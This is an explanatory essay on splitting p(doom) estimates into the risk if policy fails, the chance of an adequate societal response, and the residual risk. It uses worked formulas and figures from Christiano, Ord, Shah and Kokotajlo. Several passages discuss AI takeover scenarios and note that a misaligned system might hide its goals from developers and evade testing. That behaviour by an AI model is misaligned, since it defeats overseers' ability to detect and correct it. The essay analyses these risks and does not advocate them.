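# Splitting p(doom) into the risk if policy fails and the chance that society responds well

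## What p(doom) means and why people split it

P(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) is the probability of an event X, and "doom" is a half-joking name for the catastrophe. AI researchers, company founders and commentators use these figures as shorthand for how dangerous they think AI is. The figures are subjective because there is no record of earlier worlds that built very powerful AI, so nobody can check them the way a weather forecaster can check a 70 percent chance of rain against many similar days. A p(doom) expresses how confident someone is after weighing the arguments, and well-informed people weigh them very differently.

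Much of the worry concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If developers fail to align systems far more capable than people, the result could be an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world. A takeover might kill everyone, or it might leave people alive with no say over their future.

A listener who hears that someone's p(doom) is 20 percent still doesn't know which event the speaker means or what the speaker expects governments, companies and the public to do about the danger. Some people therefore give two probabilities: the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts effectively, and the chance that somebody does.

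### Which catastrophe

In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who then led the non-profit Alignment Research Center, showed how much a p(doom) estimate depends on which event it refers to. He had seen people misinterpret numbers he quoted on a podcast, so he responded with a list of separate estimates. In the list, "powerful AI" means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" means more than half.

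| Event | Christiano's estimate | What makes up the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those AIs build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from takeover; 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from takeover; 9% from the other deadly causes; 15% from failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

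Any of these numbers could pass for "Christiano's p(doom)", and the largest is more than twice the smallest. This has confused at least one reader, who put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80 to 90 percent and thought Christiano's number for the same event was closer to 20 percent than to 50. Their estimates were closer to each other than the reader had thought.

People whose p(doom) figures are far apart can also agree on the event that most listeners care about. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12 percent in a podcast interview and put extinction by 2050 at 9 percent or more. A critic of those figures had a p(doom) of 60 percent but put extinction by 2050 at 10 percent. They disagreed mainly about how much permanent damage AI might do after 2050, or without killing everyone.

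None of these numbers is precise. Christiano advised readers to treat his as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer the same question with 50 percent one day, 66 percent the next and 33 percent the day after. The gap between 20 and 22 percent in the table is therefore meaningless, but the gap between 22 and 46 percent is not, because Christiano reached the larger figure by counting further bad outcomes on top of those in the smaller one.

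### What the speaker expects people to do

Christiano said, when asked, that the figures were all-things-considered estimates, which took into account that people would try to prevent the worst. An overall estimate of p(doom) like this already allows for whatever the speaker expects society to do about the risk.

An overall estimate can hide important disagreements even when it names the event precisely. Suppose two people both put the chance of AI takeover at 22 percent. One thinks that alignment will probably be manageable, that companies will solve most of it because badly behaved products don't sell, and that governments will contribute little. The other thinks takeover is close to certain unless governments step in, and expects them to do so with strict and effective controls. These two people would disagree about almost every decision that follows from their estimate. If a treaty on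 AI collapsed, for example, the second would see it as a disaster, while the first might not be much alarmed.

Conditional probability lets us tell these two people apart. It is the probability of one event given that another happens, written P(A | B), where the bar means "given". Suppose a commuter has an unreliable alarm clock and, on mornings when it fails, an 80 percent chance of missing the train. Over a year the commuter misses far fewer than 80 percent of trains, because the alarm usually rings. The 80 percent depends on the timetable and the commuter's sleeping habits. A better clock would fail less often, which would reduce the number of missed trains without changing the 80 percent.

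In symbols, P(A | B) equals the probability that A and B both happen, divided by the probability of B. Christiano's table allows one such calculation. Takeover has a probability of 22 percent, and takeover that kills most people within ten years has a probability of 11 percent. Dividing 11 by 22 gives one half. Given a takeover, in other words, Christiano thought it about as likely as not that most people would be dead within the decade. (The chance that they would die of it eventually must be at least that high, since some deaths could come later.)

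A commenter replying to Christiano's list proposed estimating the risk conditional on how humans respond. The commenter put the risk of extinction, takeover or disempowerment at 95 percent or more if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective. Building a transformative AI system seemed to the commenter somewhat easier than aligning one, so without radical changes in society things would go badly almost whatever else happened. The commenter treated the chance that governments, companies and other relevant actors react correctly and avert this outcome as a separate probability. The commenter was not optimistic about it but gave no firm number, because the estimate required a judgement about human behaviour on a global scale and shifted with the news.

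An adequate response is action by governments, companies or others that is meant to avert the catastrophe and meets a standard stated in advance. The failure risk is the probability of catastrophe if there is no adequate response; the commenter's 95 percent is an example. The response probability is the probability that an adequate response happens. To calculate an overall estimate from these two numbers, one also needs the probability of catastrophe if there is an adequate response.

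The commenter said they wanted to separate two kinds of disagreement that an overall estimate combines. People may disagree about intelligence and alignment as technical problems. They may also disagree about how the future will play out politically, including how states compete, how powerful people and organisations behave, and whether efforts to govern AI work. Evidence about one is often of little use in judging the other. For example, an experiment on whether a model conceals its goals can provide evidence about alignment, but not about how a legislature is likely to act.

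Christiano replied that he would perhaps give a 50 percent chance of takeover with no policy effort, against 22 percent with realistic efforts. He added that it was not clear what "no effort" would mean, and he and the commenter were not assuming quite the same thing. Even so, he thought the gap between his 50 percent and the commenter's 95 reflected a real disagreement. Christiano said he had very little idea how hard the problem would turn out to be, and that the arguments for takeover as a strong default had not persuaded him. The commenter found such arguments close to decisive. Their overall estimates would have shown only that one of them was more worried. Comparing their estimates of the risk if policy fails shows that much of their dispute is about the technology, and a better forecast of what Washington or Beijing will do would not resolve that part.

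### Ord's two bullets

The same distinction appeared three years earlier, applied to a wider set of dangers, in *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, a 2020 book by the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord. It covers existential risks, which are threats that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or something like an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Ord estimated the chance of such a catastrophe this century at one in six. AI that is not aligned with human values contributed most, at one in ten. Engineered pandemics were the next largest named threat, at one in 30, and he put nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each.

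Ord explicitly labels these as overall estimates. He explains that they allow for the possibility that humanity starts taking the risks very seriously, and that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed "business as usual", with concern and resources staying at their present level. He thought publishing the higher figures would have misled readers by overstating the chance that a catastrophe actually happens.

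In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said the chance of existential catastrophe this century would be about one in three if humanity carried on mostly ignoring the risks while its power grew. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in a six-chamber revolver. He thought humanity would probably remove one bullet before pulling the trigger, and could remove nearly all the danger with enough effort. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode recorded around the book's release, Ord said the chance of getting through the century could be 99 percent if people handled the risks very well.

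Ord gave separate numbers for a world that carries on as it is, for the world he expected, and for a world that does very well. The halving from one in three to one in six reflects his judgement of how people will respond to the dangers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he expected clearer signs of the technologies' power, along with some near misses, to make the world take the risks seriously, and that the arguments for acting were strong enough to persuade a broad public. Someone who accepted his whole account of the dangers but found this too hopeful ought to put the risk closer to one in three.

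Ord's reasons for not leading with the business-as-usual figure apply to any failure risk. A probability normally means a best guess at how likely something is. A best guess that assumes certain trends will hold is harder to interpret, because it is unclear which trends are meant and whether they stay level or keep growing at the same pace. When Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether business as usual meant continuing roughly the present efforts rather than making none, Ord agreed that it did. He also conceded that a forecast that includes the public's response is awkward in a book that urges the public to respond. He allowed that one in three might in some sense be the better headline figure, because it comes closer to showing how much there is to gain by acting.

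Ord's doubling applies to all existential risks together, so it does not follow that his business-as-usual figure for AI would be one in five. He did split his AI estimate, but in a different way. He gave about a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.2 gives the one in ten. The 20 percent is conditional on the technology arriving, not on policy failing, so it still takes into account whatever Ord expected people to do to make the technology safe.

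### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, dislikes asking people for a p(doom) because he thinks the figure conveys almost nothing about how they think the world works. He proposed a question he considered more informative, which is what minimum policy a person believes is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. In 2008 he had already advised against using non-numerical reasoning to produce what look like numerical probabilities, and he has said that he avoids forcing his own intuitions into that form.

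A sympathiser illustrated the worry with averages. Two people at a party each say that their list of numbers averages seven. They conclude that they agree, although the lists may have no numbers in common, and they no longer realise how little they know about each other's lists.

That is a good argument against comparing bare overall estimates, but it has much less force against conditional ones. Several people in the discussion that followed replied that those who work on preventing takeover reason with conditional risks all the time. They ask how likely takeover is if AI systems turn out to scheme, which means hiding their real goals from their developers, how likely it is if they do not, and how the answer changes if a cautious company leads its rivals by three years. Someone choosing between research projects has to compare the risk with and without each project, under several assumptions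 about how the technology turns out, which seems hard to do without at least rough probabilities. One participant who shared some of Yudkowsky's irritation suggested that people should at least distinguish between the risk from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and the risk all things considered. How hard the problem is and how competently humanity will handle it seemed to this participant to be fairly different questions.

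Yudkowsky's own question is also hard to answer. Critics asked whether he meant a regulator's policy, a treaty, or a policy that the leading laboratories adopt for themselves. Several measures might be enough together even if none is enough alone. Hardly any policy prevents extinction outright. Most would lower its probability, so anyone who names a sufficient policy has to decide whether "sufficient" means a remaining risk of 10 percent, 1 percent or less.

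## The formula and the third number it needs

The residual risk is the probability of catastrophe given an adequate policy response. It is easy to leave out because people tend to picture a good response as one that works.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose the commuter with the unreliable alarm clock works 200 mornings a year and the alarm fails on 20 of them. The commuter misses the train on 80 percent of those mornings, which is 16 trains. On the other 180 mornings the alarm rings, but the commuter sometimes goes back to sleep or can't find the keys, and misses 5 percent of trains, which is nine. The total is 25 missed trains in 200 mornings, or 12.5 percent. The two counts can be added because each morning belongs to exactly one group.

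The same reasoning works for probabilities. Let r be the response probability, so that the chance of no adequate response is 1 − r. Let f be the failure risk and s the residual risk. A catastrophe can come about in two ways:

- There is no adequate response, and catastrophe follows. The first part has probability 1 − r, and given that, catastrophe has probability f. The chance of both is f(1 − r).
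- There is an adequate response, and catastrophe follows anyway. The chance of both is s × r.

Adding the two gives the overall estimate:

**p(doom) = f(1 − r) + s·r**

This formula is the two-case version of the law of total probability. The law works for any number of cases, as long as they don't overlap and together cover every possibility, so a forecaster could also divide society's response into more than two grades.

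The result is an average of the failure risk f and the residual risk s, weighted by the response probability. It is close to f if an adequate response is very unlikely and close to s if one is nearly certain. It always lies between the two, so someone whose overall estimate is higher than both has made an arithmetic mistake or changed the meaning of "doom" partway through.

### What the shortcut leaves out

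The commenter on Christiano's list who suggested separating the two questions also suggested recombining them by multiplying the failure risk by the chance that society does not respond correctly. This product, f(1 − r), is the first half of the formula. It gives the right total only if s is zero or there is no chance of an adequate response.

With the commenter's failure risk of 95 percent and a response probability of 10 percent, the shortcut gives 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 percent. Raising the response probability to 50 percent lowers the result to 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5 percent. Both response probabilities are illustrative.

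The commenter described a correct reaction as one that averts the default outcome. This supports the shortcut, because a reaction that averts the catastrophe leaves no risk of it, by definition. But then r has to cover whether the response works as well as whether anybody makes it. To estimate r, a forecaster would need a view on how hard alignment is, which the split was supposed to keep separate. The alternative is to choose a standard that an observer could check at the time, such as a treaty with inspections in force by a certain date, though a response can meet it and still fail.

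Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if his group's plan goes ahead. The plan, published in 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let each other verify the slowdown. He gave the estimate in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026. He thinks researchers could probably solve alignment with about a decade and a great deal of help from trustworthy AI systems, but he isn't sure. Part of the difficulty is that a capable system with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer had any reason to, so years of careful testing might not catch it.

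How much the omission matters depends on r. The table gives the overall estimate for several values of r and s, with the failure risk fixed at 95 percent. The s = 0 column shows the estimates the shortcut produces.

| Response probability | s = 0 | s = 10% | s = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18.5% | 36.5% |

The residual risk hardly matters in the top row because an adequate response is so unlikely. The shortcut therefore probably makes little difference for someone as pessimistic about society's response as the commenter. Someone who expects governments to act has much more reason to avoid it, because in the bottom row a residual risk of 10 percent nearly doubles the total.

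### Running the formula backwards

Several people have published a failure risk and an overall estimate without saying how likely they think an adequate response is. Rearranging the formula gives the response probability that their figures imply. If p is the overall estimate, then

**r = (f − p) / (f − s)**

The numerator is how much the speaker expects society's response to reduce the risk. The denominator is how much the risk would fall if an adequate response were certain.

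Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at 50 percent with no policy effort and 22 percent overall. His figures imply a response probability of 56 percent (28/50) if s is zero and 70 percent (28/40) if s is 10 percent. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he put the total risk of existential catastrophe, from all sources, at one in three under business as usual and one in six overall. His figures imply a response probability of 50 percent if s is zero and about 71 percent if s is 10 percent.

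So a ten-point difference in s, the unstated residual risk, changes the implied response probability by 14 points for Christiano and 21 for Ord. The two published figures can't determine both unknowns, but they do set limits, because s can't be higher than the overall estimate. If Christiano's residual risk were 22 percent, the formula would put the probability of an adequate response at 100 percent.

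The calculation also goes wrong if the two published figures describe different events. Christiano's 50 percent is for takeover. Pairing it with his 46 percent for an irreversibly damaged future would imply a response probability of only 8 percent with s at zero, so he would seem to have almost no faith in policy. A subtler mismatch came up in the discussion itself, where Christiano first compared the 50 percent with his 22 percent for any takeover, then said his view was closer to 50 percent for takeover by systems that humans build. His overall estimate for that narrower event was 15 percent. Pairing the 50 percent with this figure implies a response probability of 70 percent with s at zero, and nearly 88 percent with s at 10 percent.

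The inputs are also too imprecise to support a firm answer. Christiano said his answers might move between 33 and 66 percent from day to day. If his failure risk moved that much while his overall estimate stayed at 22 percent, the implied response probability would range from one third to two thirds, even with s fixed at zero.

Neither Christiano nor Ord gave a value for r or s, so these results are not their forecasts. Ord came closest to giving a residual risk when he said that enough effort could remove nearly all the danger. That suggests a value near zero, but only for an outstanding response, and an adequate response could fall short of that.

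Treating the response as a yes-or-no event also simplifies what Ord and Christiano believe. Ord expected humanity to remove one of the revolver's two bullets. The formula with r at 50 percent and s at zero instead describes a coin toss that decides whether humanity removes both bullets or neither. Both give a one in six chance of dying. In Ord's picture, however, people most likely make a partial effort and go on living with a substantial risk, whereas after the coin toss they are either safe or in as much danger as before. Christiano likewise compared no effort with realistic efforts. He may have thought that a middling effort was almost certain and would bring the risk down to about 22 percent, in which case a coin toss doesn't describe his view.

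Kokotajlo has given two of the three numbers the formula needs to produce an overall estimate. He and his co-authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens (r) at 5 to 20 percent, as 80,000 Hours reported, and he puts the residual risk at 15 percent. His failure risk is less definite. He thinks it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI under present race conditions, but without Plan A, governments might still shut AI development down or slow it slightly without a treaty. Suppose that the risk without Plan A, averaged over all those possibilities, is 60 percent. The overall estimate is then about 58 percent if r is 5 percent, and 51 percent if r is 20 percent. Catastrophes that happen despite the plan account for at most three points of that, so nearly all of the total comes from the failure risk, the number he hasn't stated.

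### How much each number moves the total

The formula also shows how much the overall estimate changes when one of the three numbers changes and the other two stay fixed.

| Change | Effect on the overall estimate |
|---|---|
| r rises by one point | falls by (f − s) points |
| f rises by one point | rises by (1 − r) points |
| s rises by one point | rises by r points |

Here f − s, 1 − r and r are expressed as fractions, so if f is 95 percent and s is 5 percent, each extra percentage point of response probability lowers the total by 0.9 points. The first row comes from writing the formula as f − r(f − s), which is the failure risk minus the reduction expected from the response. In the other two rows, a change in the failure risk is multiplied by 1 − r, the probability that there is no adequate response, and a change in the residual risk is multiplied by r, the probability that there is one.

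The commenter remarked that, because their failure risk was so close to 1, changes in their overall estimate came entirely from the response probability. But the table shows that f can still have a large influence on the total for such a person. If r is 20 percent, each one-point change in f changes the total by 0.8 points, so a discovery that lowered f from 95 to 50 percent would lower the total by 36 points.

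The reason is that f itself seldom moves much. Someone at 95 percent can go up by five points at most. They also can't expect their estimate to fall on average, or they should have lowered it already. Possible falls therefore have to balance possible rises, and since the rises are small, large falls have to be rare. By their own reckoning, the chance that the next piece of evidence will bring them down to 50 percent or lower can't be more than one in ten. The response probability has more room to move. If it starts at 20 or 30 percent, an election or a summit can shift it a long way in either direction, and with f near 1 and s near zero, each point of that shift changes the total by almost a point.

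Christiano, by contrast, put the failure risk at 50 percent, so it could rise as much as it could fall. A convincing experimental result about alignment could therefore change his overall estimate as much as a new law could.

The gap f − s also measures what an adequate response is worth, because it is the amount by which the risk falls if a world that would have had no such response gets one. Ord considered a headline figure of one in three, which was this gap with the residual risk taken to be close to zero. Christiano never stated a residual risk, so his gap could be anywhere from 28 to 50 percentage points.

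Reading f − s as the value of a response also requires assuming that the response causes the difference. People who spent last night in hospital are more likely to die this month than people who slept at home, but that doesn't show that hospitals are dangerous, because the two groups differed before anyone was admitted. Similarly, governments might respond mainly in worlds where AI has already done something frightening. If those worlds were more dangerous to begin with, f − s would understate what the response achieves. If governments respond mainly where the problem is easy to solve, f − s would overstate it.

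### The same total for opposite reasons

Suppose Ruth puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 90 percent if society doesn't respond adequately (the failure risk) and at 5 percent if it does (the residual risk). She thinks the chance of an adequate response is 70 percent. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 30.5 percent.

Colin thinks the technology is probably manageable, so he puts the failure risk at 33 percent. He has little confidence in governments, so he puts the chance of an adequate response at 10 percent. His residual risk is 8 percent. His overall estimate is 0.33 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1, which is also 30.5 percent.

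If anyone asked them for a p(doom), both would say "about 30 percent". The table gives their new totals after various changes.

| Change | Ruth's total | Colin's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| An adequate response becomes 10 points more likely | 22% | 28% |
| The failure risk falls by 10 points | 27.5% | 21.5% |
| The residual risk falls by 5 points | 27% | 30% |
| An adequate response becomes impossible | 90% | 33% |

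Ruth should care most about keeping the political response she is counting on from collapsing. If it did, her estimate would almost triple, while Colin's would hardly change. She has good reason to support the kind of work Kokotajlo recommends to make an agreement possible, such as devices that let rival countries check each other's data centres, and legal protection for whistleblowers. She should also care about the quality of the response, since she expects one to happen. Removing her residual risk would lower her estimate by 3.5 percentage points.

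Colin gets more from funding work that makes AI safer when governments do little. He might fund alignment methods that are cheap and effective enough for companies to adopt for their own commercial reasons. A ten-point fall in the failure risk lowers his p(doom) by nine points and Ruth's by three. Improving the details of a treaty that he doesn't expect anyone to sign would barely change his p(doom).

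These comparisons leave out how hard it is to move each probability by a point. Making an adequate response certain would lower Ruth's total by 25.5 points and Colin's by 22.5, so he has nearly as much to gain from it as she does. He just thinks such a response is much less likely. A campaign that could raise the response probability from 10 to 60 percent would take 12.5 points off his total, so he should prefer it to the research that lowers his failure risk by ten points.

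## What counts as a failed response

A failure risk assumes that no adequate response happens, which leaves open what happens instead. Governments might do nothing, pass a weak law, or sign a treaty that one side breaks. The reference policy is the state of policy that a forecaster assumes when giving a failure risk. Forecasters have assumed at least four different things:

- Nobody makes any effort to prevent the catastrophe. Christiano's 50 percent is roughly of this kind.
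- Present policy continues, as in Ord's one in three.
- One community makes no further effort, while everyone else responds as the forecaster expects. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a widely cited estimate of this kind in 2019.
- People make efforts that prove insufficient. The commenter who gave 95 percent meant this.

The choice can greatly change the number even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. Suppose Nadia thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. The table gives the risk she would expect in each case and the resulting failure risk.

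| Reference policy | Risk if alignment is easy | Risk if alignment is hard | Failure risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effort by anyone | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Present policy continues | 4% | 76% | 40% |
| One community does nothing more | 2% | 48% | 25% |
| Present policy continues and proves insufficient | Does not arise | 76% | 76% |

The first three failure risks are averages of the easy and hard cases. The last row uses only the hard case, because Nadia thinks present policy is good enough if alignment is easy.

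Anyone who thinks effort helps will assign a higher risk to a world with no effort than to one where present policy continues. Whether losing one community is worse than everyone continuing as they are now depends on whose work the forecaster is relying on. Nadia expects governments and companies to do more than they do now, so she considers the loss of one community less risky. Someone who thought that community was doing nearly all the useful work would rank its absence as a greater risk.

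### What "no effort" leaves in

Christiano gave 50 percent for a world with "no policy effort whatsoever", but in that world firms might still deal with the problem because they wanted to make a good product, or because their employees and leaders were modestly concerned.

Another participant doubted that this could work, since some firms would be careless even if others weren't. Christiano replied that it was unclear whether a mixture of cautious and careless firms would lead to a takeover. His scenario also allowed developers to sell AI systems to police forces and armies, which would use them to enforce the law and win wars. It excluded only the passage of a lot of new anti-AI laws and developers becoming paramilitaries.

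That world includes a good deal of public effort. Christiano acknowledged that he found it hard to separate voluntary measures from government regulation, and he called the resulting ambiguity serious.

When he narrowed the 50 percent to takeover by AI systems that humans build, he also changed the condition to "no effort to avoid takeover". The new condition rules out precautions that the old one allowed, such as a company testing its own models for hidden goals when no policy requires it. Takeover by AI systems that humans build is only one kind of takeover, so his figure for any takeover under the new condition must be at least 50 percent.

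Christiano then considered a longer period. If nobody made any effort into the indefinite future, he expected eventual takeover to be quite likely, perhaps 80 to 90 percent, provided nothing else went wrong first. A forecaster can get from 50 percent to that range without becoming more pessimistic about any particular AI system. If each generation of systems carried a separate 50 percent risk, the total would be 75 percent after two generations and 87.5 percent after three. (Christiano did not give this calculation.)

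He also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent counterfactual (an imagined alternative to what actually happens). One has to picture people who watch AI systems become more dangerous for decades and never try to restrain them. Such people would differ from real people in other ways too, and it is hard to know what else about their world to keep the same.

### Efforts that prove insufficient

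The commenter replied that Christiano had misread the condition. The condition behind the 95 percent was that whatever policies and voluntary measures people tried were insufficient, given how large the risk turned out to be, not that nobody tried. A sufficient policy would have to be enormous if a small team could secretly build a superintelligence in a few months with a handful of graphics processors, but a much milder one might be enough if the technical problem were different.

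Defining failure as an "insufficient" response avoids having to imagine a world with no effort to prevent catastrophe, but it can make the failure risk meaningless. If "insufficient" just means that a catastrophe happened anyway, the failure risk is 100 percent by definition. Someone who thinks AI is almost harmless would have to give the same answer as someone who expects it to kill everyone.

The commenter allowed that humanity might survive by luck even if policy is too weak to prevent doom robustly, but thought this very unlikely and said it would take a really big miracle.

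Allowing for luck keeps the definition from being circular, because an insufficient effort no longer has to end in catastrophe. The 95 percent estimate could then be wrong. A policy that cut the risk to 40 percent would not prevent doom robustly, but people would survive more often than not. To reach 95 percent, a forecaster has to think that such partial successes are rare and that policies which fall short usually leave catastrophe almost certain, which someone could reasonably dispute.

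It still isn't a usable standard, because nobody could tell at the time whether a policy was sufficient without already knowing how hard alignment is. Even if humanity survived, people could argue about whether the policy had worked or they had been lucky.

The definition also excludes cases where alignment is easy from the failure risk, as the last row of Nadia's table shows. She puts the risk at 40 percent if present policy continues and 76 percent if it continues and proves insufficient, although her beliefs and what governments do are the same in both cases. If an experiment persuades her that the chance of alignment being easy is 70 percent rather than 50, her risk under present policy falls from 40 to about 26 percent. Her risk given insufficient policy stays at 76 percent, while the chance that present policy suffices rises from 50 to 70 percent. A finding about the technology alone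 therefore changes r but not f, which defeats the purpose of the split.

Christiano's 50 percent and the commenter's 95 percent are a poor measure of how much they disagreed. Christiano's figure includes worlds where the problem is easy enough for firms to handle, which the commenter left out because they needed no further policy. Christiano said that someone confident that takeover was a real problem, and hard to fix, might reasonably double his takeover probabilities. Doubling his 50 percent gives 100, so Christiano's estimate of the failure risk, on the commenter's definition, might also have been close to 95 percent.

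Christiano and the commenter did disagree about how likely the hard case was. The commenter was fairly confident that a small team would eventually be able to build superintelligence in secret, perhaps within a few years, that aligning it would be dramatically harder than building it, and that many builders wouldn't notice the difficulty. Christiano had little sympathy for confidence in either direction.

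### When one community stands aside

In August 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and more optimistic than most of his colleagues. In the transcript, *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interviewer asked how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah said 80 to 90 percent and then leaned towards 90, though he felt that was too confident.

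By the time Rohin Shah summarised the conversation in his newsletter about five months later, the 90 percent figure had appeared in several wordings. Two of them mention longtermists, who give great weight to the far future and often work on preventing extinction.

| Source of the wording | Who does nothing more | What goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's question | "Us", meaning people doing safety research or similar work | Things go well |
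| AI Impacts' summary | Current longtermists | AI does not cause extinction by working against humans |
| Forum post introducing the interview | Nobody named | AI systems are safe |
| Shah's newsletter | Longtermists | AI does not cause an existential catastrophe |

A reader of the forum post noticed the differences between the wordings. If 90 percent were right under all of them, there would be almost no chance of a terrible outcome that left people alive, which seemed much too strong. Shah picked AI Impacts' narrow wording as the best of those the reader listed. He had been thinking only about AI systems that pursue goals other than ours. He also warned against taking the number too seriously, because at another time of day he might have said 80 or 95.

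The forum wording is the most misleading of the four because it doesn't say whose intervention is absent, so it seems to describe a world where no one intervenes. Shah expected a great deal of intervention. He thought AI would improve gradually, that systems would fail in minor ways before they could fail catastrophically, and that researchers would fix the underlying faults. He also expected the institutions building AI to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He thought longtermists would be one of many groups arguing for caution. The remaining 10 percent is therefore his estimate of the risk if most of society responds, and he gave no figure for a world in which it doesn't. Putting 10 percent into the formula as f would count that response twice.

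In the comments, Shah said his 10 percent estimate was conditional on no action from longtermists. Supposing that their work could halve the risk, he put his unconditional estimate at one in 20, and said this number was even more made up than the first. Surprisingly large efforts might lower it to one in 25 or one in 30, and very successful ones to one in 1,000.

He then raised both estimates to account for worlds in which AI capabilities jump suddenly. In the interview he had put the chance of doom at about 70 percent if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week. The revision added about five points to his conditional estimate and four to the unconditional one, making them roughly 15 and 9 percent. Longtermists' work would thus remove five of the original ten points but only one of the five new ones, perhaps because a sudden jump leaves little time to use it.

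The one-community condition makes sense for someone deciding whether to join that community, because it isolates the difference the community makes. Shah said that Ord, who preferred not to attach conditions to his estimates, had liked this one when they discussed it in person.

In another of the interviews that Shah summarised, Christiano also estimated the risk without action by longtermists. He thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could cut this to 5. He may have become more worried by 2023, when he gave a figure of 50 percent, but the two figures do not show that he was five times as worried. The earlier one measured lost value instead of the chance of takeover, and it assumed that everyone except longtermists could still act.

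### A climate scenario mistaken for a forecast

Climate researchers have argued for years about RCP8.5, an emissions scenario from 2011 in which annual carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. It is a baseline scenario, meaning it assumes no additional effort to address climate change, a condition many readers forgot. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5*, a May 2026 article, that modellers chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the baselines then available. It was a bad case even for a world that made no additional effort, but many people presented it as "business as usual" and the most likely outcome.

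Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this in *Nature* in 2020. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that the scenario's cumulative emissions were within 1 percent of the historical total, and that it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that lower scenarios fitted fossil-fuel emissions better. In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy stood by their comparison, which used total carbon dioxide emissions. The dispute was therefore partly about which emissions to count, but Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy had also changed the reference policy by using a scenario without climate policy to describe a world that had some.

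*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the next set of scenarios, judged emissions that high to be implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. President Trump announced that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The climate publication Carbon Brief replied in *Factcheck* (2026) that the committee does not develop scenarios and had made no such admission.

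Some critics thought RCP8.5 was never plausible, and they may be right. But emissions now look lower partly because of policy, so the lower outlook doesn't prove that they were. A 95 percent risk of AI catastrophe if policy fails would be just as hard to check if governments acted and no catastrophe followed.

The baseline also affects how much credit policy gets. Expected warming by 2100 has fallen by about 1.7 °C measured against RCP8.5, but by about 0.7 °C measured against the average baseline. Hausfather and colleagues think the smaller figure is much easier to justify, though they say nobody can know the true baseline. The value of an adequate AI response, f − s, has the same weakness, since an extreme reference policy makes any response look better.

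The new scenarios no longer include worlds without climate policy. Hausfather (2026) reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that warming reaches 2.9 °C by 2100 in the scenario closest to today's policies and 3.3 °C in the highest one, which assumes that governments roll policies back. Readers can compare those assumptions with existing laws, but they still need to know what date "today's policies" refers to, because policies change. Climate Action Tracker, a monitoring project, lowered its warming projection based on governments' policies and action from 3.6 °C in 2015 to 2.6 °C in 2026.

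### A definition that forecasters can use

To make a failure risk usable by other people, a forecaster has to give a standard that an observer could check, a date, the actors who must meet the standard, and the catastrophe in question. For example, an adequate response might require that by the end of 2030:

- the United States and China each have a law in force under which a company needs a government licence before it spends more than $1 billion on training an AI model; and
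- inspectors from each country have visited data centres in the other to check that companies are complying.

If the catastrophe is an AI takeover by the end of 2050, the failure risk is the probability of that takeover given that either requirement is unmet at the deadline. These definitions make most awkward cases easy to classify.

| What happens | Adequate response? | Which number it affects |
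|---|---|---|
| Only the United States passes the law | No | f, which is lower if one country's law helps |
| Both countries meet the standard in 2032 | No, because they are late | f, which is lower if late action helps |
| A takeover happens in 2029, before they meet the standard | No | f |
| They meet the standard in 2030 and abandon it in 2035 | Yes | s, which is higher if abandoning it is dangerous |
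| They meet it, but a secret project causes a takeover | Yes | s |

A response can miss the standard and still reduce the risk. Suppose Nadia thinks that, if the two countries miss it, there is a 60 percent chance that present policy more or less continues, with a takeover risk of 40 percent; a 30 percent chance that one country regulates strictly on its own, with a risk of 30 percent; and a 10 percent chance of a late agreement, with a risk of 20 percent. Her failure risk is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 35 percent. That is lower than her 40 percent for present policy and her 50 percent for no effort at all, although her view of the technology is the same in all three estimates.

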